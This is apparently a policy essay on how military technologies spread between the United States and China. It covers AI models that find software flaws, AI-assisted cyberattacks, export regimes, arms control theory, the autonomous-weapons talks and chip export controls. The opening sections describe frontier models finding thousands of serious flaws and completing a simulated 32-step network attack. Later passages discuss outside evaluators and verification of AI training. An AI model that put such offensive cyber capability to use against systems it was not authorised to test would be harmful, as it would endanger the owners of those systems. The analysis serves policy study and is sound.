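By April 2026 the concern had shifted to models that could find new flaws themselves. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a dozen launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and about forty other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed in an operating system for 27 years. That month OpenAI similarly offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work, only to vetted defenders.

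Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview that April on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no defenders, so the result is better evidence about unmonitored networks than about well-guarded ones.

These restrictions rely on defenders fixing flaws before attackers get similar models. Defenders had little time, given that Anthropic warned about the Chinese model GLM-5.3 less than six months later. Companies such as Microsoft can send a fix to millions of computers within days, but a hospital or water company may take years to replace old equipment. A model that finds flaws quickly therefore helps software makers most, and helps owners of old equipment only if someone pays to replace it.

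A model that can find new flaws also stays useful for longer than a single exploit. APT31's copied exploit stopped working on updated computers once Microsoft fixed the flaw it relied on, but such a model can still find other flaws after any one fix. If the model's weights are open, nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded.

### Whether skill is still the bottleneck

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks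 it had seen.

Reports to Japan's privacy regulator suggest how large the rise may be. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) cites 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, at least seven times the daily rate in the spring, when there were fewer than 200 a month. Investigators think many of the breaches involved AI, but the total does not show how many would have happened without it.

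A lack of skill therefore no longer does much to prevent attacks on poorly defended organisations. An unreliable agent is good enough for criminals, who can try thousands of targets and ignore the failures.

Skill still matters for the cyber operations that armed forces care about most. A warship's crew will want to know whether a cyberattack on an enemy radar will work when they need it, and they cannot rely on an AI agent that sometimes produces false results. Someone has to understand the radar, rehearse on a similar one and judge whether the attackers still have access. AI can help with each of these tasks, but a military that relies on it needs people who can recognise when it is wrong.

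The United States and China already have such people, so AI will probably increase the number of their operations more than the difficulty of the targets they can reach. It may help China more than the United States with routine espionage, because Chinese agencies tolerate failed and easily detected attacks that American agencies would avoid.

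## International regimes: when shared rules slow the spread

American and Chinese hackers can keep copying each other's tools partly because neither government has promised not to own them. For other military technologies, governments have accepted three kinds of shared rules: suppliers' agreements, limits on what states may possess or do, and transparency measures.

In a suppliers' agreement, the states that make a technology decide together what they will not sell and to whom. The agreement limits spread at the access stage and does not need the buyers' consent. If it includes one of two rivals but not the other, the excluded rival faces an embargo. That state may pay more and wait longer, but it can still develop the technology, buy it from non-members and sell its own version to anyone.

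A limit on possession or use slows the spread of a technology mainly at the adoption and integration stages. A government that has promised not to field a weapon has less reason to build factories and train crews for it. If both rivals accept the same limit, each gets the other's restraint in return for its own, but each must be able to tell whether the other is cheating.

Transparency measures, such as notices of missile tests or visits to exercises, leave states free to own what they like. These measures could slow the spread of technology by reducing fear, since a government that knows its rival has 50 missiles need not prepare for 500. They could also speed it up, because visiting officers may see something worth copying.

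### CoCom and the Soviet Union

The closest precedent for denying technology to a great power is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 to keep weapons, nuclear equipment and militarily useful civilian goods from the Soviet bloc. Members agreed on lists of goods without signing a treaty, and each enforced the lists through its own laws. Any member could veto an exception. They also applied the embargo to China, more strictly than to the Soviet Union for part of the 1950s, and eased it in the 1980s, when China had become useful against Moscow.

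The Soviet lag was clearest in computers. IBM delivered its first System/360 machines in 1965, and Soviet and East European engineers had a copy in production around 1972. In the mid-1980s, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union was about five years behind in microelectronics, roughly half the gap of a decade earlier, and attributed much of the narrowing to illegal purchases.

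These figures are upper limits on the delay CoCom caused, because Soviet industry would have lagged even without an embargo. Planners rewarded factories for meeting quotas, not for trying new designs. Soviet consumer goods were also poor, although CoCom hardly covered them. The Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson, who studied the embargo's first two decades, concluded that it had done little to slow the Soviet economy or military.

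The embargo clearly mattered for some items. Soviet shipyards could not make quiet propellers until Toshiba Machine sold them better milling machines, though that one company's sale was enough to end the embargo's effect on this technology.

In CoCom's time, nearly every maker of advanced computers and machine tools was based in a member country or depended on a company that was. No export control regime has that advantage over China today, because China itself makes a large share of the world's drones, batteries and robots. American chip controls come closest to CoCom's approach, but they rest on national law rather than shared rules.

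CoCom ended in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 with Russia as a founding member. It now has 42 members, and China is not one of them. The members agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods and tell each other about some sales and refusals, but none can veto another's sale. Changing the lists requires consensus, so Russia can hold up new entries.

Wassenaar is also the only one of these regimes that has tried to control hacking tools. In 2013 its members added systems for delivering "intrusion software" to its control list. Security researchers complained that the wording could require them to get a licence before sharing details of a software flaw with a colleague in another country. In 2017 the members exempted reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The change was sensible, but it left a large exemption in a rule covering code that anyone can email.

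### The missile regime and armed drones

Armed drones are a better test of suppliers' agreements, because many countries wanted them and the rules covered only some of the sellers. The seven leading industrial democracies announced the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987, and it now has 35 mostly Western members. EU Non-Proliferation E-Learning's *Uncrewed military systems* explains that the regime is not based on a treaty. The founders included drones because they expected drones to become another way to deliver weapons of mass destruction.

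The strictest rule of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers any rocket or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank that wants the regime loosened, traces both numbers to an American working group in 1983. The weight came from a nuclear weapons laboratory's estimate that the lightest bomb a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kilograms. The group based the range on Korea, the most compact theatre it could imagine, where 300 kilometres was about the shortest distance that would interest a military planner. Members promise a "strong presumption to deny" exports of these Category I systems. They review exports of a longer list of parts and materials, called Category II, case by case, and promise not to sell an item that another member has refused to sell.

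CSIS credits the Missile Technology Control Regime with slowing or rolling back missile programmes in Iraq, South Africa and Brazil. Its members held most of the technology at the time and could concentrate on a few buyers of missiles like the Soviet Scud.

The rules limited American sales of armed drones but did not hold back the wider market. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020), in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, counted 18 countries that obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019. Before 2011, only the United States, Britain and Israel had them. Eleven of the 18 bought from China, while the United States sold only to France, according to the full essay, reprinted in Majalla. Nine of China's eleven customers were not democracies when they first acquired the drones. Over the whole period, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire them.

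*China's Drone Diplomacy* describes China as a "supplier of last resort" for militaries in Asia, the Middle East and Africa. Jordan, for example, bought armed CH-4 drones from China after Washington turned down its request for American drones in 2014. By 2019 it was trying to sell them.

China applied to join the missile regime in 2004, but the members doubted its record on missile exports and did not admit it. GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, nonetheless described China in 2020 as refusing to take part. Membership might have changed less than expected, because the Category I payload threshold suited a crude nuclear bomb, and a drone can destroy a tank with a far lighter payload. China says its export drones fall just below the threshold, and its Wing Loong II has a reported payload of 480 kilograms. Turkey has belonged to the regime since 1997 and still sold the Bayraktar TB2 widely,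 because the TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms.

The regime was not the only limit on American drone exports. The United States also set its own conditions, including promises that buyers would obey international law and not use the drones for unlawful surveillance of their own people. Buyers who disliked those terms had a reason to buy from China instead, regardless of the drone's payload.

The United States has since reinterpreted the rules three times. In July 2020, after years of lobbying by American manufacturers, the Trump administration announced that it would treat drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II (Kimball 2020, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*). CSIS complains that State Department officials then added new delays and conditions. In January 2025 the Biden administration gave officials more room to approve Category I sales to certain partners. That September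 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports as it does those of crewed fighter aircraft. The change could allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers to Saudi Arabia, according to Kuramitsu (2025) in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*. An American official said the aim was to stop "ceding that space to Turkey and China".

None of this affected what the United States sold to China, because American law had barred such sales since 1989, but the regime did affect the rivalry indirectly. The University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You* reports that 220 Chinese drones were delivered to 16 countries in a decade and notes that the makers could apply lessons from abroad to production. Those lessons were useful because China had not fought a war with these drones itself. By leaving those customers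 to China, the United States may have helped its rival improve its drones.

China was due to tighten its export controls on drones and their components on 18 November 2026, according to Militarnyi's *China to Tighten Export Controls on Drone Engines, Autopilots and Communication Systems* (2026). Beijing set these rules alone, as Washington does for chips, and they do not bind other supplier countries.

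### Why rivals rarely agree to limits

A limit that bound both rivals would avoid the problem of the missing supplier, but such limits are rare, even though an arms race is expensive and usually leaves both sides about where they started. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments avoid these limits because inspectors would see more than whether a rival is cheating. The common explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but inspections can make cheating visible, so that fear can't fully explain why limits are rare.

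Their model has two states. State B can try to arm in secret, at a cost *k*, and succeeds in any period with probability λ. State A detects an attempt with probability τ. Write *G* for what B would gain by being armed, compared with being caught, and *S* for what the two sides together save by keeping a deal. A deal without inspections can last if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

where δ, a number below 1, measures how much the two sides care about the future. The right side is B's temptation to cheat. The left side is what B stands to lose, which is the reward A can offer for good behaviour multiplied by the chance that A learns of the cheating, either by catching B in the attempt or because the new weapon appears.

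Suppose δ is close to 1, λ is 0.1, *k* is 1 and *S* is 10. If the weapon would be worth 50 to B, the deal holds as long as A catches at least a third of attempts in each period, but that threshold rises to two-thirds if the weapon would be worth 80. A therefore has to monitor B more closely when a weapon would change the balance of power more.

Now suppose that A's satellites and spies catch only a third of attempts, and that inspectors could raise this to two-thirds. The inspectors would also learn where B's air defences are and which of its units are short of fuel. If that knowledge makes A strong enough to prefer attacking, or winning an arms race, to keeping the deal, then B is safer without inspectors. No level of inspection satisfies both states, so there is no deal. The model implies that if inspections revealed only violations, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting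 the weapon.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three settings. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s after it had given up most of its banned weapons, because Saddam Hussein believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow him. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, and France would not accept limits without inspections. The powers limited only large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited arms that each could monitor on its own, and accepted inspectors in the few cases where they thought the secrets at risk were minor.

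Those three arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the pattern is hard to dismiss. But the evidence has a weakness, because governments that do not want a deal can claim that verification is impossible rather than admit that they hope to win. Archives reduce this problem, since officials are franker in private, but do not remove it.

Vaynman adds in a later book that political upheaval can make an agreement possible. When a new leader or unrest makes a rival harder to predict, a state that had expected only deception may risk an agreement with intensive inspections.

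### Which technologies lend themselves to limits

Some technologies make the trade-off much worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain the difference with two variables. One, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether military and civilian versions come from the same production lines, how armed forces deploy it, and how fast an owner could convert one version into the other. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look harder.

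The other variable, integration, is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses are highly integrated. Inspecting them is dangerous because inspectors can learn much more than what they came to check. A team that checks a factory for armed drones may learn how the country makes all its drones, including the batteries and motors of commercial ones.

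| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell military from civilian | Best prospects. Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Deals that rely on spying or on restricted inspections. Warships, aircraft, tanks |
| Hard to tell apart | Deals with intrusive inspections of a narrow activity. Nuclear material | The "dead zone". Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space systems since 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe tested the scheme on every type of armament they could identify. They split these 24 technologies into 29 cases because some changed over time. The technologies that changed provide the most persuasive evidence. In 1964, for example, the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos,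 while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. American analysts could now tell from above which was which, so Washington stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides limited their missiles in the SALT agreements.

Satellites, by contrast, became harder to distinguish from weapons. Early ones had obvious purposes, and in 1967 the superpowers agreed to ban nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators asked the Americans to count the Space Shuttle as a weapon, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

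The evidence for the scheme is thin in places. Only two cases fall in the cell with the best prospects, and only five in the dead zone. One of those five is the motor vehicle, which no great power has had much reason to ban. The Reagan administration, which blamed verification for the failure of the anti-satellite talks, was also planning space-based defences that a treaty might have restricted.

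### Placing AI, robots and cyber tools

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. A model that plans delivery routes and one that plans a bombardment may look the same from outside, and telling them apart could mean giving inspectors access to systems that countries also use for other purposes. As AI spreads into more equipment, each inspection would risk exposing more of those systems.

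The prospects for control look slightly better when AI's components are considered separately. Model weights fall in the dead zone because anyone can hide a file. A large data centre is harder to hide because it needs as much electricity as a town and satellites can see it being built. Few companies can afford one. If the two governments agreed to limit all large training runs, inspectors would not have to decide which were military, but the limit would also hold back the civilian AI that both countries want.

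Inspectors who watched an AI training run could learn how to repeat it. To avoid this, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally record a short fingerprint of the model they are training. The owner would later show inspectors how the training had produced those fingerprints, without publishing the model. Rival states have not tried this with each other. It would also miss smaller training runs, which matter more as developers learn to get the same results with less computing.

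How easily robots can be limited depends partly on their size. An uncrewed combat jet is about as easy to recognise as a crewed one, so limits on numbers could work, as they have for aircraft. A small quadcopter used to film weddings can be modified in an hour to drop a grenade. Norinco's robot wolves, which use the same chassis to carry sensors or rifles, show that military and civilian ground robots are also becoming harder to tell apart. Drones were once easier to limit. Vaynman and Volpe count early drones among the technologies that states managed to restrict, and place drones in the dead zone only from 2006, as cheap commercial models spread.

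The disclosure problem is especially severe for cyber tools. Companies that test their own defences use the same software as intruders. Showing an exploit to an inspector would reveal how it works, as using it on a rival's network can. Unlike counting a rival's warships, counting its exploits would therefore make them less effective.

When weapons cannot be inspected, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states agree on rules for behaviour instead. Other states can see whether a state has shut down a hospital's computers even if they cannot see its cyber tools. However, they learn of a violation only after the damage is done, and they may argue for months about who carried out a cyberattack.

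### The November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, most participants wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia argued the existing laws of war were enough. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument.

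*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened. The first draft called for negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed all its operative parts to mark the wording as disputed. On Friday the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term few people in the room seemed to understand, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both, and they were removed by half past three.

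Under the final text, a group of experts is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide at the end whether the instrument should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the meeting, called this a "significant step forward". Løvold, who favours a treaty, thinks supporters should now pursue it elsewhere. The convention's record gives reason for pessimism, because it has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to the Guardian, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

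Russia and the United States did the most to block a treaty, but China's position would not obviously produce a strict one either. China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. Under its definition, among other criteria, humans cannot stop such weapons once they are running, and the weapons can change their own behaviour beyond what people expect. Few armies want weapons like that, so China could sign such a ban and keep nearly everything it is developing.

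Violations of a stricter ban would be hard to detect. The only difference between a drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that does not can be a software setting, which the owner could change within hours of an inspection.

### Declarations, norms and bilateral talks

Looser commitments have done no better recently. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on responsible military AI in The Hague in 2023, where both the United States and China endorsed a general call to action. At the Seoul summit in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed blueprint. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the declaration, but neither the United States nor China did. The texts were voluntary each time, so fear of inspections cannot explain the fall in support.

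The two governments have agreed to more on cyber operations. In 2015 both accepted a list of eleven voluntary norms at the United Nations. For example, under these norms states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure and should encourage people to report software flaws responsibly. UN members reaffirmed the norms in 2021 and agreed in July 2025 to create a permanent forum to discuss them.

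The norm against attacking infrastructure covers attacks but not the years of preparation for them, which Washington most wants to stop. In the Volt Typhoon campaign, for example, hackers who sit quietly in an American power company's network have not yet damaged anything, so the norm does not cover what they are doing. The norms also do not keep either side from acquiring tools.

Direct talks between Washington and Beijing have produced one notable statement on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that people, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement has no definitions and no means of verification. It matters mainly because it shows that the two governments can reach some agreement on military AI.

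Since then the talks, including the 2026 meetings in Chengdu and Shenzhen, have been mostly about commerce.

The most ambitious proposals of 2026 came from the AI industry. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. In November he set out a plan that included outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

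Amodei proposes legislation, which would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. Chinese models are about seven months behind, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a quarter and two-fifths of the American lead if Chinese laboratories kept going at the same speed. An international version would avoid that loss, but each side would need to know that the other was waiting. Evaluators inside the laboratories could confirm this, but they would also see the methods that the laboratories most want to hide.

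### Whether regimes cause restraint or follow it

Sceptics doubt that any of this diplomacy matters. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank, draws on a 1992 book by the strategist Colin Gray, who argued that arms control must fail because hostile states will not limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. In his view, they sign only when they were already willing to do without the weapon. NIPP adds that Washington tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

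The US-China record partly supports this view. Chinese break-ins at American companies declined after the 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi on commercial cyber theft, but the security company FireEye, which tracked 72 suspected Chinese groups, found that the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year earlier. The American indictment of Chinese officers in May 2014 and Xi's reorganisation of the military fit that timing better. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons also required little change from either country, since human control was already American policy and no one has shown that China planned otherwise.

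The ban on blinding lasers is harder to classify because both countries gave up a weapon that was within reach, but neither army had been counting on it to win a war. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently. China's Norinco was advertising such a weapon that year, and the US Army was developing one, which the Pentagon cancelled as the talks ended. Both countries later joined the ban.

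States can also use a treaty to compete. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims that governments bring to negotiations (disarmament, stability and advantage) and finds that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. A government seeking an advantage will agree to give up something it wants if its rival gives up more, a possibility that Gray's argument leaves out.

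The Washington naval treaty of 1922 is one of two cases that count strongly against the sceptics. Britain, the United States and Japan were all building or planning more battleships when they agreed to limit them, and they scrapped ships already under construction. The Americans turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan similarly converted the *Akagi* and *Kaga*. The treaty limited a weapon that admirals badly wanted, but it also hastened the move to aircraft carriers, which replaced battleships. It collapsed in the 1930s after Japan pulled out.

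The other case is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States left in August 2019, after accusing Russia of cheating, and tested a banned missile 16 days later. In 2024 it sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines. The United States evidently could have built these weapons earlier and had some desire to, and the treaty is the most likely reason it didn't. China had never joined. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95 percent of China's land-based missiles would have broken the treaty, and American officials later gave those missiles as another reason to leave it.

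## National export controls where no shared regime exists

American chip controls rest on national law, so Washington can tighten or drop them at any time. Denying chips to China works only if four conditions hold: China needs the chips, it cannot make them or buy them from another country, smugglers cannot bring in enough to matter, and the controls hurt China more than they hurt the United States.

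### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, introduced its first broad restrictions on AI chips in October 2022. BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations it performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The 2022 rule applied to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at high speed.

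Nvidia soon designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that calculated as fast as the restricted ones but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 BIS restricted both chips by dropping the data-exchange test, and Nvidia then designed the H20. With a TPP of about 2,370, the H20 is poor at training models, but it has faster memory than the restricted H100 and is good at running trained models.

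| Date | American decision | What happened to Nvidia's sales |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts chips that are both fast and well connected | Nvidia replaces the A100 and H100 with the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | BIS drops the connection test | Nvidia replaces the A800 and H800 with the H20 |
| April 2025 | BIS requires a licence for the H20 | Nvidia stops sales and writes off $4.5 billion |
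| July–August 2025 | Donald Trump allows the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue | Beijing discourages companies from buying it |
| January 2026 | BIS agrees to consider H200 sales case by case | The first deliveries arrive in August |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Nvidia has already stopped licensed shipments to China |

The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20 by BIS's measure, so the January 2026 decision was a large reversal. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, and that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies. The government collected its share through a 25 percent tariff on chips shipped from Taiwan through the United States.

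Beijing then became the main obstacle. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 each, and AsiaOne reports that another 600,000 were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter ending in October. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that would pay for about 80,000 H200s, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sales or the 600,000 figure is too high.

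Nvidia told investors on 17 November that it was no longer shipping these chips to China and did not explain why.

### How much AI developers need the chips

Chinese developers have wanted American chips. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. However, new evidence from an American laboratory suggests that a single model needs less computing than most outsiders had assumed, so Chinese developers may be able to compete without those chips.

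Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and some of those models advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from earlier models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The later gains came largely from reinforcement learning.

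A company with only 10,000 H200s could train a model using 10²⁶ operations in about ten months, and a company with 100,000 could do it in about a month. These estimates assume that an H200 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, of which a well-run laboratory might use 40 percent. Several Chinese companies therefore each already have enough chips to train a model on the scale of most 2026 Claudes.

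The result would probably not be as good as Claude, because the Chinese company would not have Anthropic's algorithms. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers. The finding that training compute was below 10²⁶ FLOPs also applies to most Claude models, not all. A reply to backslashN (2026) on the forum LessWrong, in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

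Discovering better algorithms also requires computing. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers must run many experiments to find out which ideas work. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the pace of software progress as proportional to *L*⁰·⁵⁵ × *C*⁰·⁴⁵, where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is the computing available for experiments. In this model, a Chinese laboratory with as much research labour as an American one but a fifth of the computing would progress at 0.2⁰·⁴⁵, or about 48 percent, of the American pace. It would need nearly four times the American laboratory's labour to keep up. The exponents are rough guesses, and the model leaves out what the laboratory could learn from papers, open models and distillation.

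A laboratory short of chips may also gain less from what others publish. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help more as training runs get larger. In a made-up example, the same technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a large run four times as efficient. A developer limited to small runs might test such a technique and discard it.

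China therefore needs advanced chips to build a national AI industry, but much less to train any one model. Chip controls can reduce how many experiments Chinese laboratories run and how many users and AI agents they serve. They are unlikely to stop a well-funded laboratory from training one strong model for the Chinese military. Kaplan's finding also implies that a rival's methods are more valuable to acquire, whether by hiring or theft, because a company with enough chips for one good training run mainly lacks the knowledge of how to use them.

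### Whether China can make the chips or buy them elsewhere

China cannot easily buy equivalent chips from another country. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the leading AI chips with American technology, and the United States claims authority over foreign products made with such technology. TSMC therefore risks American penalties if it makes restricted chips for Chinese customers.

Chipmaking machines are harder to control because American companies do not make all the important ones. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced printing machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands followed that September with controls on some of ASML's less advanced machines and tightened those controls a year later. These allies acted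 under their own laws, as CoCom members did, but without CoCom's common list or vetoes.

The allied rules still let Chinese companies buy many older chipmaking machines. As Chinese chipmakers stocked up on them, China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 36 percent in 2024. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC used these kinds of machines to produce a 7-nanometre processor for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, which went on sale in August 2023. American officials had hoped to keep China from making such chips. To make them, the older machines have to print some layers several times, which raises costs and causes more defects.

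Huawei also got chips from TSMC by deception. CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million processor dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips after intermediaries hid who the customer was. The most powerful Ascend model at the time used two dies, so this was enough for about a million chips. In June 2025, Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If both figures were right, the TSMC dies were enough for about five times as many chips as Huawei could make in 2025.

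Output has grown since then, but it still falls short of demand. In September 2026 Huawei brought the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by nine months but admitted that it could not make enough chips (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). The Straits Times expects the chip to go on sale in 2027 and says Huawei still trails Nvidia's best products (*Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, 2026).

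Chinese suppliers look much stronger when judged by market share, which does not measure supply. If Nvidia leaves and nobody replaces most of its chips, Huawei's share rises even though Chinese laboratories have less computing than before. Huawei told reporters that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, though ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) notes that this rests on the company's own data. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expects the two companies to dominate, and analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese companies to eventually make 90% of sales.

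The total number of chips China makes is also a poor guide. China made about 451 billion in 2024, 39 percent more than in 2022, but most were simple parts for cars, appliances and phones. Computing capacity is a better measure. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. They could identify only a fraction of these supercomputers, and Chinese companies have reason to hide theirs.

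### Smuggling

Estimates of how many chips smugglers bring into China are very uncertain. CNAS, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), put the number for 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. CNAS also noted that BIS had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, where many of the resellers operate.

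Prosecutors have proved much less than that. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. In a Florida case announced a month earlier, prosecutors said that 400 older A100s had reached China. In the largest case, prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Supermicro in March 2026, alleging that they diverted about $510 million worth of servers to China within a few weeks in 2025 and set up dummy servers to fool inspectors.

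At about $30,000 each, 140,000 chips would have cost $4.2 billion. The Texas and Supermicro figures together come to about 16 percent of that. The comparison is rough, because the cases and the estimate cover different periods and the price of a server includes more than its chips, but it suggests that either investigators find only a small part of the trade or CNAS's central estimate is too high.

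Nvidia long denied that its AI chips were being diverted, and its CEO, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China.

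Huang is more guarded in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), where he says he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. That leaves open where the chips went after they were sold. Senators pressed him on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that recent press reports have linked to possible diversion. Huang said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia was still investigating. He also said no company could stop smuggling alone, although Nvidia has developed software, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect it.

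Smugglers probably bring in enough chips to matter to individual laboratories but not enough to replace open trade. A company building a data centre needs tens of thousands of identical chips, along with spare parts and technical support, and smugglers are bad at supplying all of these on schedule.

### Renting chips abroad

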